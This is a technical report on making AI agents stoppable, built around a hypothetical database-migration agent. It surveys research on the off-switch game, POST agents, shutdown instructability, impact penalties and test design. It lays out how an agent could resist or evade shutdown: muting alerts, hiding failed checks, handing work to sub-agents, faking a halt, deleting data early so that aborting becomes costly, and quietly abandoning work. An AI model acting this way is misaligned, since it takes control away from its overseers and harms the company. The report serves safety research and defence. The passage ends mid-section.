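The robot waits only while the value of waiting exceeds 2, the value of acting, so $p$ must be below 0.4. This limit falls as the robot becomes more confident that the action is good. If the robot is 90% sure, acting is worth 8 and waiting is worth $9 - 10p$, so it waits only if the person is wrong less than 10% of the time. In this example, a robot that favours acting defers only to people who are less likely to be wrong than it is.

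Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a more general version for a robot whose estimate of the action's value has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The advantage of waiting over the best alternative is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2 E[\pi'] - |\mu|\Pr(C).$$

The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with $E[\pi']$, which measures how much more likely the person is to allow an action as its value rises. The second is the loss the robot would expect if overrulings (event $C$) were unrelated to the action's value. If the person's decisions don't depend on the action's value, the first term is zero and the robot has no reason to wait.

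A robot is sometimes right to resist being switched off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. But a database agent could apply the same reasoning to its manager. If the manager stops the run because a lawyer has just called, and the agent doesn't know about the call, the stop may look like a mistake. It will look more like a mistake the more thoroughly the agent has checked its copy.

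Making the agent more uncertain than the evidence warrants is also an imperfect solution, because in the model it then produces less value, and the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from. The model also treats the person's decision as the agent's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with another source might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

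### Preferences only between runs of equal length

Thornley's remedy starts from a theorem. Suppose an agent prefers a long run that earns \$2 to a long run that earns \$1, as any useful money-making agent must. Suppose also that its preferences are complete, so that between any two options it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent, and any improvement breaks the tie. Now compare both long runs with a short one. If the agent is indifferent between the short run and the \$1 run, it must prefer the \$2 run to the short one. If it is indifferent between the short run and the \$2 run, it must prefer the short run to the \$1 run. It therefore can't be indifferent in both comparisons. *The Shutdown Problem* points out that adding long runs that earn \$3, \$4 and so on gives the agent more preferences, because it can be indifferent between the short run and at most one of the long ones. In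 all the other comparisons it has a preference, and so perhaps a reason to prevent or cause an early stop.

The proof fails if the agent's preferences are incomplete. The database agent's preferences were incomplete because it couldn't rank losing the oldest orders against a delay, whether the delay lasted until Friday or Monday. Thornley proposes that agents should likewise lack a preference between any two runs of different lengths, however good or bad either run is. They may have any ordinary preferences between runs of the same length. He calls this Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST, where a trajectory is the whole sequence of situations and actions until shutdown.

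"Preference" here refers only to behaviour. An agent prefers one option if it reliably chooses it, and lacks a preference if it sometimes chooses each. This suggests that a POST agent might resist shutdown half the time. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, replies that a capable agent never chooses directly between a short run and a long one. Whatever it does, it might be stopped early or it might not. In this example, the agent wants only to make paperclips:

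| Choice | Paperclips if stopped early | Paperclips if stopped late | Chance of an early stop | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 | 3 | 90% | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 | 2 | 10% | 1.8 |

An ordinary maximiser compares the options by the last column and resists shutdown. A POST agent compares them separately at each length, and allowing shutdown yields one more paperclip at both lengths. Resisting would only make a long run more likely, which the agent doesn't value.

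The proof also needs the principle that an agent with no preference among several outcomes won't give anything up to change their probabilities. For example, if a wheel picks the flavour of your free ice cream and you don't mind which one you get, you won't bribe the seller to bias the wheel. The agent therefore allows shutdown whenever resisting would leave it worse off at one possible trajectory length and no better off at any other. Thornley thinks this covers almost every case, because resistance uses up time, energy or computing that the agent could use to pursue its goal.

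An agent might still disable the shutdown button by accident, for example by building its factory on top of it, so people should have several ways to stop it. A more troubling agent might take successful resistance as evidence that it was powerful enough to make ten paperclips. Resisting then looks worse if the agent is stopped early but better if it isn't, so the proof doesn't settle whether the agent would resist. Thornley expects such an agent to put very little effort into resisting, since succeeding with little effort would be even stronger evidence of power. In his example, the low-effort attempt raises the chance of surviving by only 0.01 percentage points. This is less reassuring if the agent can disable the stop with a single command, because very little effort might then be enough.

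#### What it costs

To make these agents useful, Thornley adds conditions under which they maximise expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is. Suppose an agent can take \$1 now or invest it to get \$3 later, and gets nothing from the investment if it is stopped early. Adding up the earnings from the two lengths with equal weight gives \$2 for taking the money now and \$3 for investing, so the agent invests. That is sensible if the chance of an early stop is 1%, but the agent still invests if the chance is 99%, when investing earns 3 cents on average. Like the compensated agent, it doesn't adjust its plans when a stop becomes likely.

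Thorstad thinks POST sacrifices too much performance. In one of his examples, an agent collects coins on a grid for two steps, or for five if it presses a button that delays shutdown. A conventional agent presses the button to collect more coins. A POST agent presses it only half the time, however many coins the extra steps would bring. Thorstad compares this to arguing that you shouldn't pay your taxes because you would be better off with the money whether or not you end up in jail. That argument ignores that paying makes jail less likely.

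Thornley discusses a similar case, in which you pay someone \$10 not to smash your windscreen. Ignoring the effect of the payment would be a mistake because you prefer an intact windscreen to a smashed one. A POST agent has no such preference between long and short runs, so ignoring its effect on run length isn't a mistake by its own standards. The owner may still wish it had collected the coins, but for an ordinary company the loss seems manageable, because the company can decide how long the agent runs and doesn't need the agent to prolong the run.

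#### Training results

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, introduced a reward for training such agents. The agent faces the same environment many times without remembering which lengths it chose before. Its score each time is the share of the available coins it collects, counting only those it could have reached in a run of that length. The training program then multiplies the score by

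$$\lambda^{\,a-(i-1)/k},$$

where $\lambda$ is a number below 1, $i$ is the number of the current attempt, $k$ is the number of possible lengths, and $a$ is how often the agent has already chosen this one. With $\lambda = 0.9$ and two lengths, an agent that has chosen the long run four times in a row gets a multiplier of 0.81 for choosing it again and about 1.23 for the short run. As it can't remember its earlier choices, the best it can do is choose at random and then collect as many coins as possible.

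An updated account, *Towards shutdownable agents generalizing stochastic choice*, reports results for two small language models answering multiple-choice questions. Before training, Qwen3-8B chose the longer run with a probability of 99.5% and Llama-3.1-8B with a probability of 79%. After training, both were within two percentage points of 50%, and they almost never chose an option that was worse than another of the same length. In grid environments, the trained agents collected a share of the available coins on new grids that was 11% or 18% larger than that of conventional agents, depending on the learning algorithm. That share counts only the coins an agent could reach in the length it chose, so the result doesn't answer Thorstad's objection.

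A harder test used a kind of question the models hadn't seen in training. The models could give something up to make an early shutdown less likely, as in the paperclip example.

| Model | Average probability of paying, before and after | Questions where paying was the likeliest answer, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 62% → 30% | 59% → 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% → 23% | 53% → 0% |

How good this result is depends on how the agent picks its actions. If it always takes the most likely one, it would hardly ever give up score to influence shutdown. If it samples according to the probabilities, as language models often do, Qwen would still do so nearly a third of the time. The theory requires an agent that never does. Llama also became reluctant to influence shutdown even when doing so didn't lower its score or improved it at every length, which is slightly different from what the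 researchers intended.

#### Trammelling

Even if training creates the right gaps in an agent's preferences, an agent that plans ahead may act as though it had filled them, a problem known as trammelling. Thornley relies on resolute choice to keep agents with incomplete preferences from trading their way to a worse option, and Petersen's Dynamic Strong Maximality also prevents such trades. But an agent that commits to a plan in advance may treat shutdown differently under that plan than it would in any single choice.

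Suppose half of a database agent's jobs are easy and worth 100, the other half are hard and worth 20, and the manager stops half of each kind. The jobs that nobody stops are worth 60 on average. The agent could plan to block every stop on the easy jobs and provoke one on every hard job. Half the jobs would still end early, but the unstopped ones would now be worth 100 each, and the manager would have no control over which jobs stop. The plan still looks excellent if outcomes are compared only between jobs of the same length and provoking a stop doesn't reduce a job's value.

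A defender of POST can reply that once the agent knows it has an easy job, blocking a stop takes effort and gains it nothing at either length. An agent that judged each choice separately would leave the button alone. The reply is weaker for an agent that commits to the whole plan beforehand, which is also how it avoids the bad trades. It is weaker still if interfering with the button takes no effort. A company can make interference harder, for example by keeping the stop control on a separate system.

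### Putting shutdown first

A more direct approach is to rank obeying a stop above the task. The obvious method is to subtract a large penalty from the agent's reward if it disobeys. With a penalty of 1,000, an agent won't disobey to finish a migration worth 100, but it will disobey to finish one worth 2,000. If task rewards have no upper limit, no finite penalty is large enough for every task.

Limiting the task reward to 100 solves this when disobedience is certain, but not when it is only a risk. Even with a penalty of a million for disobeying, the agent would accept an extra chance of disobeying of just under one in 10,000 to finish the task. Any agent that adds the task reward and the penalty into a single score like this will accept some risk of disobedience.

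An agent with lexicographic priority compares its options by obedience first and considers the task only to break ties, so it never gives up obedience for a better task result. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) builds on this idea with five separate objectives in a fixed order: deferring to people, preserving their access to the off switch, telling the truth, having little impact and, last, doing the task. It implements this order with a bounded task reward and large gaps between the objectives' weights, so some trade between tiny risks remains possible.

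The second objective is necessary because an agent could obey every request it receives by making sure it receives none. A strict order of priority also has a practical drawback, because lower objectives matter only when options tie exactly on the higher ones, and exact ties are rare. For example, an agent copying records could always check once more for a new message before copying the next one, and each check would slightly reduce the risk of missing a stop. If obedience has absolute priority, the agent may never copy anything. Designers can tell it to ignore differences below some small threshold, but then they accept some risk of missing a stop for the sake of the task.

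### Instructions and the people who give them

An agent's willingness to obey stop requests is of little use if it talks the manager out of sending them. In *Human Control* (2023), Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt define shutdown instructability, a formal variant of corrigibility that requires an agent to follow shutdown instructions without inappropriately influencing the person who gives them. They show that this property leads to appropriate shutdown behaviour, preserves human autonomy and avoids harm to the user. A database agent that hides the 300 missing customers and then obeys every request would fail this requirement, because the manager doesn't have the facts that would prompt a stop.

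Inappropriate influence is hard to define. Thornley points out that an agent is resisting if it avoids an early shutdown by manipulating its user, but not if it avoids one by satisfying the user. A truthful report that all the records match may also persuade the manager to let the run continue. Whether this influence is inappropriate depends on whether the agent chose what to report to inform the manager or to prevent a stop, and the report alone may not reveal which.

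In a survey of proposals, Cullen and colleagues describe agents whose goal is to be shut down and which do useful work as a means to that end. The database agent would finish the migration because the company had promised to switch it off afterwards. However, Thornley notes that an agent that wants people to press the shutdown button might deliberately behave badly. This is safer than resisting shutdown if people notice early, but the database agent could delete the database to make the manager switch it off. Another proposal in the survey gives agents goals that expire, so that they prefer to shut down after a set time. These agents don't need to provoke anyone, but the time limit doesn't help a manager who wants to stop the agent sooner.

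### How hard the problem is

Thorstad doubts that the problem is as difficult as these theories imply. His argument concerns existential catastrophe, so he requires only that when an agent's actions would otherwise lead to one, the agent shuts down on request and doesn't try to prevent requests. He also drops Thornley's condition that the agent must not cause a shutdown, since an agent about to cause a catastrophe probably should encourage people to stop it.

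He illustrates his main objection with a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk. The dog wants to eat it, but drops it when its owner says to, because once there is an order it prefers obeying to disobeying. Thornley's theorem about buttons describes what an agent wants when nobody has asked it for anything. A request to shut down is evidence that carrying on may be dangerous, and it means that carrying on would defy someone. An agent that cares at all about human wishes may therefore shut down when asked, even if it would otherwise have preferred to keep running.

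This is a fair criticism of anyone who predicts disaster directly from the theorem. But an agent that stops because it takes a request as evidence of danger reasons like the robot in the off-switch game, and may carry on if it thinks the person is mistaken. Before any request, it may still prefer that nobody makes one. The restriction to catastrophes also leaves out most of the stops that a company needs. An agent could meet Thorstad's conditions and still delete the old records that a manager wants to keep for a lawyer, because the manager isn't warning of a catastrophe.

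### What carries over to language models

Most of these results describe an agent that maximises a utility function its designers can write down. Developers train a language model first to predict text, then to produce responses that people or automatic graders score highly. Nobody gives the model an explicit utility function, and a few words in the prompt can change what it tries to do, as they did with Grok 4 in Palisade's experiment. The theorems therefore show which incentives to look for, but not how often a given model will act on them.

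The incentive created by training is the easiest to apply to language models. Developers commonly train these models with policy-gradient methods, which make actions that led to high scores more likely. Leike and colleagues list these methods, along with Sarsa, as not safely interruptible by default, although a simple change can sometimes fix this. If a finished coding task scores 1 and a run that someone stopped scores 0, training will favour any habit that makes stops less common. That includes good habits, such as making fewer mistakes, but also harmful ones, such as hiding a failed check.

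If a developer left the stopped runs out of training, the agent would lose nothing when someone stopped it. But the remaining runs would be a biased sample, for much the same reason that the compensated agent had an incentive to choose which runs were stopped. Leike and colleagues warn similarly about using the score on uninterrupted episodes as a training objective. It is probably better to train on stop requests directly and reward the agent for stopping, as long as it can't earn that reward by provoking the request.

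Compensation is harder to apply to language models because it requires access to the agent's utility for every outcome. The off-switch game applies loosely, since a model can treat a stop as a sign that it has missed something, but nobody can extract a probability from the model to compare with the person's error rate. POST depends only on behaviour, so researchers can test it on a language model without knowing what the model values. But the proof assumes choices that never vary, and a model that samples its words rarely takes any action with probability 1.

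The length of a run is also less clear for software that people can copy and restart. If the database agent asks a sub-agent to finish the move, its own run may end on time while the work continues. Thornley argues that an agent that copies itself will pass on its neutrality about shutdown, and that making a capable copy without that neutrality would be difficult. But a language-model agent can call a different company's model, which may never have been trained to be neutral. According to the discussion accompanying *Towards shutdownable agents generalizing stochastic choice*, POST by itself guarantees nothing about sub-agents, though an agent that satisfies it wouldn't spend resources to hide them.

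Strict priority is difficult to train into a model but fairly easy to build into a harness, which can reject every further tool call after a stop. The model then only has to avoid interfering with the harness or misleading the person who can stop it.

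## Where an abort rule and a shutdown requirement come apart

An abort rule depends on the agent's remaining plan, while a shutdown requirement depends on whether a principal has told the agent to stop. Together they produce four cases:

| Remaining plan | Nobody has asked for a stop | A principal says stop |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the test | Both let the agent continue | The abort rule lets it continue, but shutdown requires a halt |
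| Fails the test | The abort rule requires a halt, but shutdown doesn't | Both require a halt |

The abort rule and the shutdown requirement may later conflict even in the bottom right corner, where they appear to agree fully. Suppose the database agent finds the 300 missing customers just as the manager tells it to stop. The abort rule alone would allow it to switch to a new plan that passes and continue, but the manager wanted the whole run to stop.

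The most important case is a sound plan that a principal wants stopped, for example because a lawyer has just asked the company to keep its old records. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) tests this case. An agent checks a server's disk space, memory and load without changing anything, and is told to halt after its first or second command, with no reason given except that the operator requested it. To comply, the agent must issue no more commands and report why it stopped. No sensible acceptability test would reject the remaining checks, so an agent that halts must be responding to the request itself.

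An abort rule worded "Continue if the plan passes" can be read as an order to continue, which would conflict with the manager's request. Changing "if" to "only if" lets the agent halt for other reasons, even when the plan passes.

### An agent with one property but not the other

Two hypothetical database agents show that an agent can satisfy an abort rule without satisfying a shutdown requirement, and vice versa. The counterexample is original, though similar results have been published.

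The first agent tests its plan before every step and halts if the plan fails the test. It treats messages from the manager as information about the database. When the manager says "stop" before step 7, the agent follows its abort rule by rechecking its copy, finds that every record matches, and deletes the original.

The second agent is perfectly interruptible because it stops as soon as an authorised person tells it to and never interferes with requests to stop. But it doesn't test its plans, so if 300 customers are missing and nobody has noticed, it deletes the original.

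Carey and Everitt (2023) give a stranger example of the first kind of agent in *Human Control*. A chatbot always manipulates its user into giving the wrong instruction about whether to shut down, then disobeys that instruction. It therefore shuts down exactly when the user would be better off without it. This makes it "shutdown aligned", their term for an agent that shuts down whenever it needs to. But if the user comes to care simply about being obeyed, the chatbot does worse than one that is switched off.

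They also prove that each property can lead to the other under certain conditions. If a person always asks for a stop when one is needed, an obedient agent will always stop when it needs to. The second database agent would then be safe without an abort rule, but the manager would have to notice every lost record in time. Conversely, an agent that is unsure what the person wants may be able to stop at the right times only by letting the person decide and then obeying. This result requires several further conditions, including that the agent doesn't shut down every time. An agent whose abort rule is based on record counts wouldn't meet the uncertainty condition, because it can be sure that the records match without knowing about the lawyer.

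### Adding the stop request to the test

An obvious repair is to make "no stop request is pending" part of the acceptability test. Let $c_t$ be the abort plan that a person has approved for a halt just before step $t$. The new acceptable set is

$$A'(h_t)=\begin{cases}A(h_t) & \text{if no stop request is pending,}\\ \{c_t\} & \text{if a stop request is pending.}\end{cases}$$

Under this clause, every plan except the approved abort plan fails once the manager says stop, so the agent must halt even if its copy is perfect. The clause also settles the case in the bottom right corner of the table, because a clever new plan fails along with the old one.

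For this to work, the harness should check for stop requests before every call and store them outside the model's context. Only an authorised person should be able to cancel a request. Otherwise the agent could decide that it had dealt with the manager's concern and resume.

The agent must also actually halt. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* describes agents that "play dead" by entering a state that closely resembles shutdown but that they can leave. A database agent would be doing much the same thing if it reported "halted" while its deletion job was still waiting in a scheduler.

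The clause applies only once a request is pending, so it does nothing to stop the agent from preventing one. For example, the agent could:

- mute the manager's alerts while tidying up the notification settings;
- schedule the deletion for 3 a.m., when nobody is watching;
- report that the copy is finished without mentioning the missing customers;
- hand the deletion to a sub-agent that won't receive the request.

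In each case, no shutdown request is pending, and the plan may pass every other part of the test. Thorstad treats shutting down on request and not trying to prevent requests as separate conditions, and the clause ensures only that the agent shuts down on request.

The clause may even give an agent a new reason to avoid requests. The first database agent had no reason to mute the manager, because it could ignore whatever the manager said. But if any request is certain to end its work, an agent trying to finish has a reason to stop requests from arriving. This follows from the standard argument about off switches. An agent could therefore do better on a test of obedience while the manager's actual control gets worse.

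Causal indifference, a method that Carey and Everitt attribute to Taylor, addresses part of this problem. The agent judges each plan in two possible futures, one where the request arrives and one where it doesn't, using weights that its actions can't change. Suppose finishing is worth 100, being stopped is worth 0, and the weights are 30% for a request and 70% for no request. Leaving the alerts on is worth 70. Muting them takes effort worth 1 and doesn't change the weights, so it is worth 69. The agent therefore leaves the alerts on, and it still has a reason to prepare for a stop.

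However, this method gives the agent no reason to keep the manager properly informed. It might leave the alerts on but never mention the 300 customers. The clause therefore also needs a requirement to report failed checks, and the harness can send the results to the manager directly. The alerts, like the stop control, should be somewhere the agent can't change them.

### Making it costly to abort

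Another weakness of the comparison test, which compares continuing with aborting, is that the agent's earlier steps help determine how bad aborting would be. The calculations below are original and use the same invented figures as before. They show what behavior a rule would reward, but not how often real agents behave that way.

At step 3, the agent estimates a 30% risk that the migration will fail. Continuing is worth −80 and aborting is worth −5, so the agent should halt. Now suppose it has been deleting each part of the old database as soon as it copied it. Aborting at step 3 would leave the company with no working database, at a cost of 200. Even if the early deletion doesn't make failure any worse, the comparison has changed:

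| At step 3, with a 30% risk of failure | Continuing | Aborting | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old database intact | −80 | −5 | Halt |
| Old database deleted early | −80 | −200 | Continue |

The plan is no better than before and passes only because the alternative is worse. The company now faces an expected loss of 80 when it could have lost 5.

An agent that shared the company's values wouldn't do this on purpose. Suppose again that there is a 30% chance of a bad copy and that the later checks would catch it. With the old database intact, the agent can halt cheaply after a failed check, so continuing is worth 68.5. With the old database gone, it is worth only

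$$0.7 \times 100 - 0.3 \times 200 = 10.$$

Deleting early therefore wastes 58.5. But the worse plan would still pass the comparison test, because its value of 10 is higher than the −5 for giving up. The test detects the problem only if "aborting" includes switching to the safer plan and someone has thought of that plan.

The incentive to delete early is stronger for an agent that training has rewarded for finishing. The rule halts the agent at any risk above 17.5% while the old database exists, but only above 50% once the agent has deleted it. If the estimated risk falls between those figures in a quarter of runs, deleting early lets the agent finish those runs too. Training could reinforce early deletion even if the agent never reasons about the abort rule.

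Carey and Everitt identify a general version of this loophole. An agent can keep the person fully informed and obey every request, yet avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable, since a sensible person won't request a stop that would do great harm. They close the loophole by requiring the agent to be cautious: shutting it down must never leave the person below some neutral level of welfare. This resembles Yudkowsky's condition that a plan should remain abortable.

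There is some reassuring evidence on a related problem, the tendency to persist with a failing choice because of what has already been invested in it. In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) had OpenAI's o4-mini invest \$10 million in one of two company divisions, told it how that division had performed, then asked it to split another \$20 million between the two. On average, the model gave its original choice \$4.65 million after bad results and \$14.41 million after good results. People in the classic version of this experiment tend to put more money into their own failing choices.

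But after the early deletion, continuing is the better option for the database agent. A perfectly rational agent would continue too, so removing sunk-cost bias from agents wouldn't help.

### Fixing the comparison in advance

The company could decide before the run that the plan must always be worth more than −5, however large the loss from aborting has become. Deleting the old database would then no longer help a bad plan pass. But if the database were already gone, this fixed rule would halt a plan worth −80 and cause a loss of 200. A fixed figure works better as a limit on individual steps. The harness could refuse any step after which aborting would mean a loss of more than 10, unless a person approves it. This would block early deletion before it could affect the comparison, but it would also block the deletion at step 7 of the original plan.

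Research on side effects shows that an agent's behavior can depend heavily on the baseline, the state with which its effects are compared. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) tests several baselines in small grid worlds. When the baseline is the starting state, an agent passing a conveyor-belt restaurant takes a sushi dish off the belt to stop a hungry person from eating it, because eating it would be irreversible. A database agent with this baseline might block new customers from registering.

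Another baseline is the state that would exist if the agent had never acted. In one gridworld, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The agent then puts the vase back, because the vase would have broken if the agent had never acted. Similarly, an agent that rescued data from a failing disk might later destroy the data. *Low impact agency* (2023) adds that this baseline can push an agent to reverse its earlier actions without considering the harm this would do.

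*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) instead compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. This avoids both problems, but it never penalizes doing nothing, even just after step 7, when the applications have no database. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans make the same objection in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021), and give the example of a car on a motorway, where doing nothing probably means a crash.

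### Charging for lost options

A company could also penalise the agent for reducing what people can still do. Krakovna and colleagues measure this by the average loss of reachability across all possible states:

$$d(s_t;s'_t)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\max\big(R(s'_t;s)-R(s_t;s),\,0\big).$$

$R(x;s)$ measures how easily the agent can reach state $s$ from $x$, $s_t$ is the current state, and $s'_t$ is the baseline. Suppose that after the copy is finished, the company might want to go back to the old database, run both databases for a while, start the move again, or use only the new database. Deleting the original makes the first three impossible, so $d$ is 0.75. Deleting a temporary file leaves all four possible, so $d$ is 0. A cruder measure based only on whether the agent can restore the baseline exactly would give both deletions the maximum penalty.

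The baseline also affects whether the penalty discourages early deletion. If the agent compares every state with one in which it never acted, deleting the database at step 4 of 10 incurs the penalty seven times, while deleting it at step 10 incurs it once. If the agent compares each action only with doing nothing at that moment, it incurs the penalty once in either case. The second method removes the incentive to put the vase back on the belt, but also removes the extra penalty for closing off options sooner than necessary.

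Lindner and colleagues warn that the penalty is hard to set. If it is too high, the agent does nothing, and if it is too low, the agent causes damage. The useful range may be so small that a designer who gradually lowers the penalty skips over it. They also examine a proposal to prevent offsetting by rewarding the agent for as long as its task remains complete, and point out that this reward would give the agent a new reason to prevent shutdown.

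The paper's most useful suggestion for an abort rule is to treat a high penalty as a signal to ask a person. The company then doesn't need to put an exact value on its old database. It only needs a measure that reliably distinguishes deleting the database from harmless steps.

### Letting someone else judge

If the agent estimates both the risk and the loss from aborting, it can change either estimate to produce a preferred verdict. A separate judge prevents this. But a judge brought in after the early deletion will also conclude that the agent should continue, because −80 for continuing is better than −200 for aborting. The judge has to rule before the agent takes any step that would greatly increase the loss from aborting.

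Other experiments by Barkett and colleagues suggest that the judge should be chosen carefully. Two copies of o4-mini escalated their commitment in 99.2% of trials when they discussed an investment as equals, but in only 46.2% when one made the decision and the other advised. A judge that has to reach agreement with the agent may therefore be worse than one that decides alone. In the simple version of the task, a newcomer was no stricter. It gave a predecessor's failing division \$5.18 million, slightly more than the model gave its own.

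In another experiment, o4-mini played an executive who had championed a failing division for two decades, and it gave that division an average of 69% of a \$50 million budget. The prompt also tied the executive's stock options to the division, so continuing to invest may have been a reasonable way to play a self-interested character. This makes the result weaker evidence of bias than it appears. All these results come from one 2025 model, but they are a good reason not to give the judge any stake in the run.

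### Abandoning work that people want finished

The opposite problem occurs in the bottom left corner of the table, where the plan fails the test, nobody has asked for a stop, and the company wants the work done. In the earlier example of a database on a failing disk, the agent halts because a 3% risk is above its 2% limit. The manager doesn't expect the disk to survive the night and would have accepted a 30% risk.

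The agent has followed its abort rule and disobeyed no stop request. A shutdown requirement doesn't normally protect the company against this, because it concerns what happens when people want the agent to stop. Carey and Everitt's definition of a shutdown-aligned agent allows the agent to shut down too often. Thorstad's version of the problem includes a separate condition that the agent should otherwise pursue its goals competently, which an agent that quits every difficult task would fail.

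Stopping after the deletion does far more harm than stopping before it, and an agent that wanted its own way could exploit this. It could refuse to connect the applications until the manager agreed to a different design, and the manager would have little choice. This is another of this report's own inferences, and there is no evidence that agents do this deliberately. Still, limiting the harm caused by an abort protects the company both from an agent that won't stop and from one that threatens to stop.

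Abandonment is also worse when the agent hides it. Anthropic's constitution says that Claude should never regard an unhelpful response as automatically safe. It also says that if Claude declines all or part of a task, it should make that clear and not deliberately do worse work while implying that this is its best. A database agent that quietly skips the hardest 10% of the records has abandoned part of the job without giving anyone a chance to object.

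### Safeguard or unilateral action

There is a good case for letting agents stop themselves. Anthropic calls such stops an important kind of oversight, and people are less involved in harder tasks. On its public interface, 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% for highly complex ones. Bonagiri and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to send all their Bitcoin to an address saved in a note that contains two addresses. Given only the option to quit, the agent recognises the ambiguity but picks an address anyway. With explicit instructions about when to quit, it stops and asks, and the user would surely have welcomed that stop despite not requesting it.

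Sometimes the danger comes from the principals, and an agent that stopped only when they asked would then provide no protection. Anthropic, for example, wants Claude to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, including Anthropic.

The argument against letting an agent halt on its own judgement is that the decision may belong to someone else. The agent can be wrong about the facts or about how much risk the company accepts. Bonagiri and colleagues' results don't resolve this, because their safety score measures the risks of the tool calls an agent makes and may barely reflect the harm from leaving a necessary job undone. They acknowledge that quitting is a coarse response, and suggest that agents learn to choose between asking a question, requesting permission and ending the task.

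The instructions already sensibly rule out quitting when the agent has another action that is definitely safe, or when it can safely gather more information first. So the database agent should investigate the missing records before giving up on the move.

The strongest reason for an agent to stop on its own initiative is that the manager can usually reverse a mistaken halt but not a mistaken deletion. This argument holds only while halting does little harm. After the deletion, stopping can leave the manager with as little choice as continuing would.

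### When asking a person settles it

Pausing to ask often resolves a disagreement between the agent's test and the company's wishes. For example, the agent might report a 3% risk, and the manager might approve continuing because the disk is failing. This works only if someone can answer in time, waiting is safe, and that person knows enough to decide.

An agent can sometimes do better by acting without asking, even when the person overseeing it is perfectly rational. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) describes a game in which a person wants to delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the agent knows which version its code works on. If the agent always asks before running the code, the person's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0. But this policy blocks code written for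 version 1.0 on the system where it would work. That code does only minor harm when it fails on version 2.0, so the agent can do better by running it without asking.

This is a stronger argument for sharing information than for bypassing people. If the agent could report which version its code needs, the person could make the right decision every time. A database agent that asks only "May I delete the old copy?" similarly leaves the manager without the information needed to decide. It should include the record counts and list the applications that still use the old database.

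*Act or Escalate?* (2026) also finds that models have very different implicit thresholds for passing a decision to a person, and that neither a model's size nor its design predicts them. Two Qwen3.5 models of different sizes differed by 25 percentage points, and GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini by 38. After a model upgrade, an agent could therefore ask much more or much less often, even with the same instructions.

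Those differences could matter a great deal at step 7. If asking costs 5, a wrong deletion costs 500 and the manager always answers correctly, the agent should ask whenever the risk of a mistake is above 1%. The paper found that telling models the costs and giving them more time to reason brought their decisions close to optimal, and further training improved them more. However, it tested yes-or-no predictions with known costs, and a company may not know what its old records are worth until it needs them in a legal dispute.

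Asking plays a different role once a principal has said stop. The manager has made the decision, so the agent should halt first and raise any objection afterwards. If it were allowed to keep working while it argued, it could finish deleting the database before the argument ended.

The company also has to decide in advance what the agent should do if nobody answers. Before the deletion, the agent can wait, but if the disk is failing, waiting may lose everything. The manager could therefore authorise the agent beforehand to finish copying but not to delete. If the deletion has already happened, the agent should follow the approved abort plan and keep trying to reach someone.

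## Testing whether the agent can be stopped

A test of an agent needs trials with sound and faulty plans, each with and without a stop request:

| | No stop request | Stop request |
|---|---|---|
| Sound plan | The run should finish, and a halt is a false abort | A halt shows that the agent obeys |
| Planted fault | A halt shows that the abort rule works | The agent must halt and must not switch to a new plan |

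A tester who always plants a fault before asking the agent to stop can't tell whether it halted because of the fault or the request. And if every trial calls for a halt, an agent that never starts work gets a perfect score.

### Preparing the trials

The company needs a disposable copy of its database, applications and cloud account for testing. Before the first trial, it should also decide what counts as a pass. The *Case Study* (2026) by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a guide to deploying OpenClaw, gives the same advice.

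The tester should then try to reach the real database from the test environment and confirm that the attempt fails. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents* describes Anthropic's disclosure that a few of its models reached live systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had left the test environments connected to the internet. IMDA recommends attempting forbidden actions, because system settings can fail to enforce a written policy.

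It makes sense to test the harness before the model. The tester replaces the model with a short script that ignores every stop, keeps proposing deletions, starts new processes and tries to change the harness's settings. If any deletion, new process or settings change goes through after a stop, the fault is in the company's own software, and making the model more obedient will not fix it. Once the harness passes, the tester puts the model back.

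### Where to inject requests and faults

For the original ten-step database move, the main trials are:

| Moment | Stop request, with a perfect copy | Planted fault, with no request |
|---|---|---|
| During copying | The copying job ends and the original is intact | The new server's disk fills up, and the agent halts or makes a safe new plan |
| After the checks, before the agent proposes the deletion | No deletion | 300 customers vanish from the copy, and there is no deletion |
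| After the agent proposes the deletion, before the harness passes it on | The harness drops the call | The harness counts the records again and drops the call |
| After the harness passes it on, before any reply | The harness finds out whether the deletion happened and reports it | The harness does the same and raises an alarm |
| Just after the deletion | The approved abort plan restores service | The agent alerts someone and takes the least harmful course left |

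A person can't reliably type "stop" between the agent proposing a deletion and the harness carrying it out. The test program therefore has to detect the proposal and send the stop request automatically.

The test should remove the 300 customers from the copy after the agent's checks have passed, without triggering an error message. An agent that relies on its earlier result will then delete the original, while one that checks its plan against the current state will not. Once the original is deleted, stopping isn't enough to pass, because the applications also need a working database.

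The tester should send stop requests through every channel staff might use, including chat messages from a phone, and vary the wording. Some trials should force a context compaction shortly before the request. Others should include an instruction the agent ought to ignore. Tsipursky, in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, suggests hiding a supposed new security policy in a document the agent has to summarise. A fake stop order in a customer record would test the same weakness.

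### What to measure

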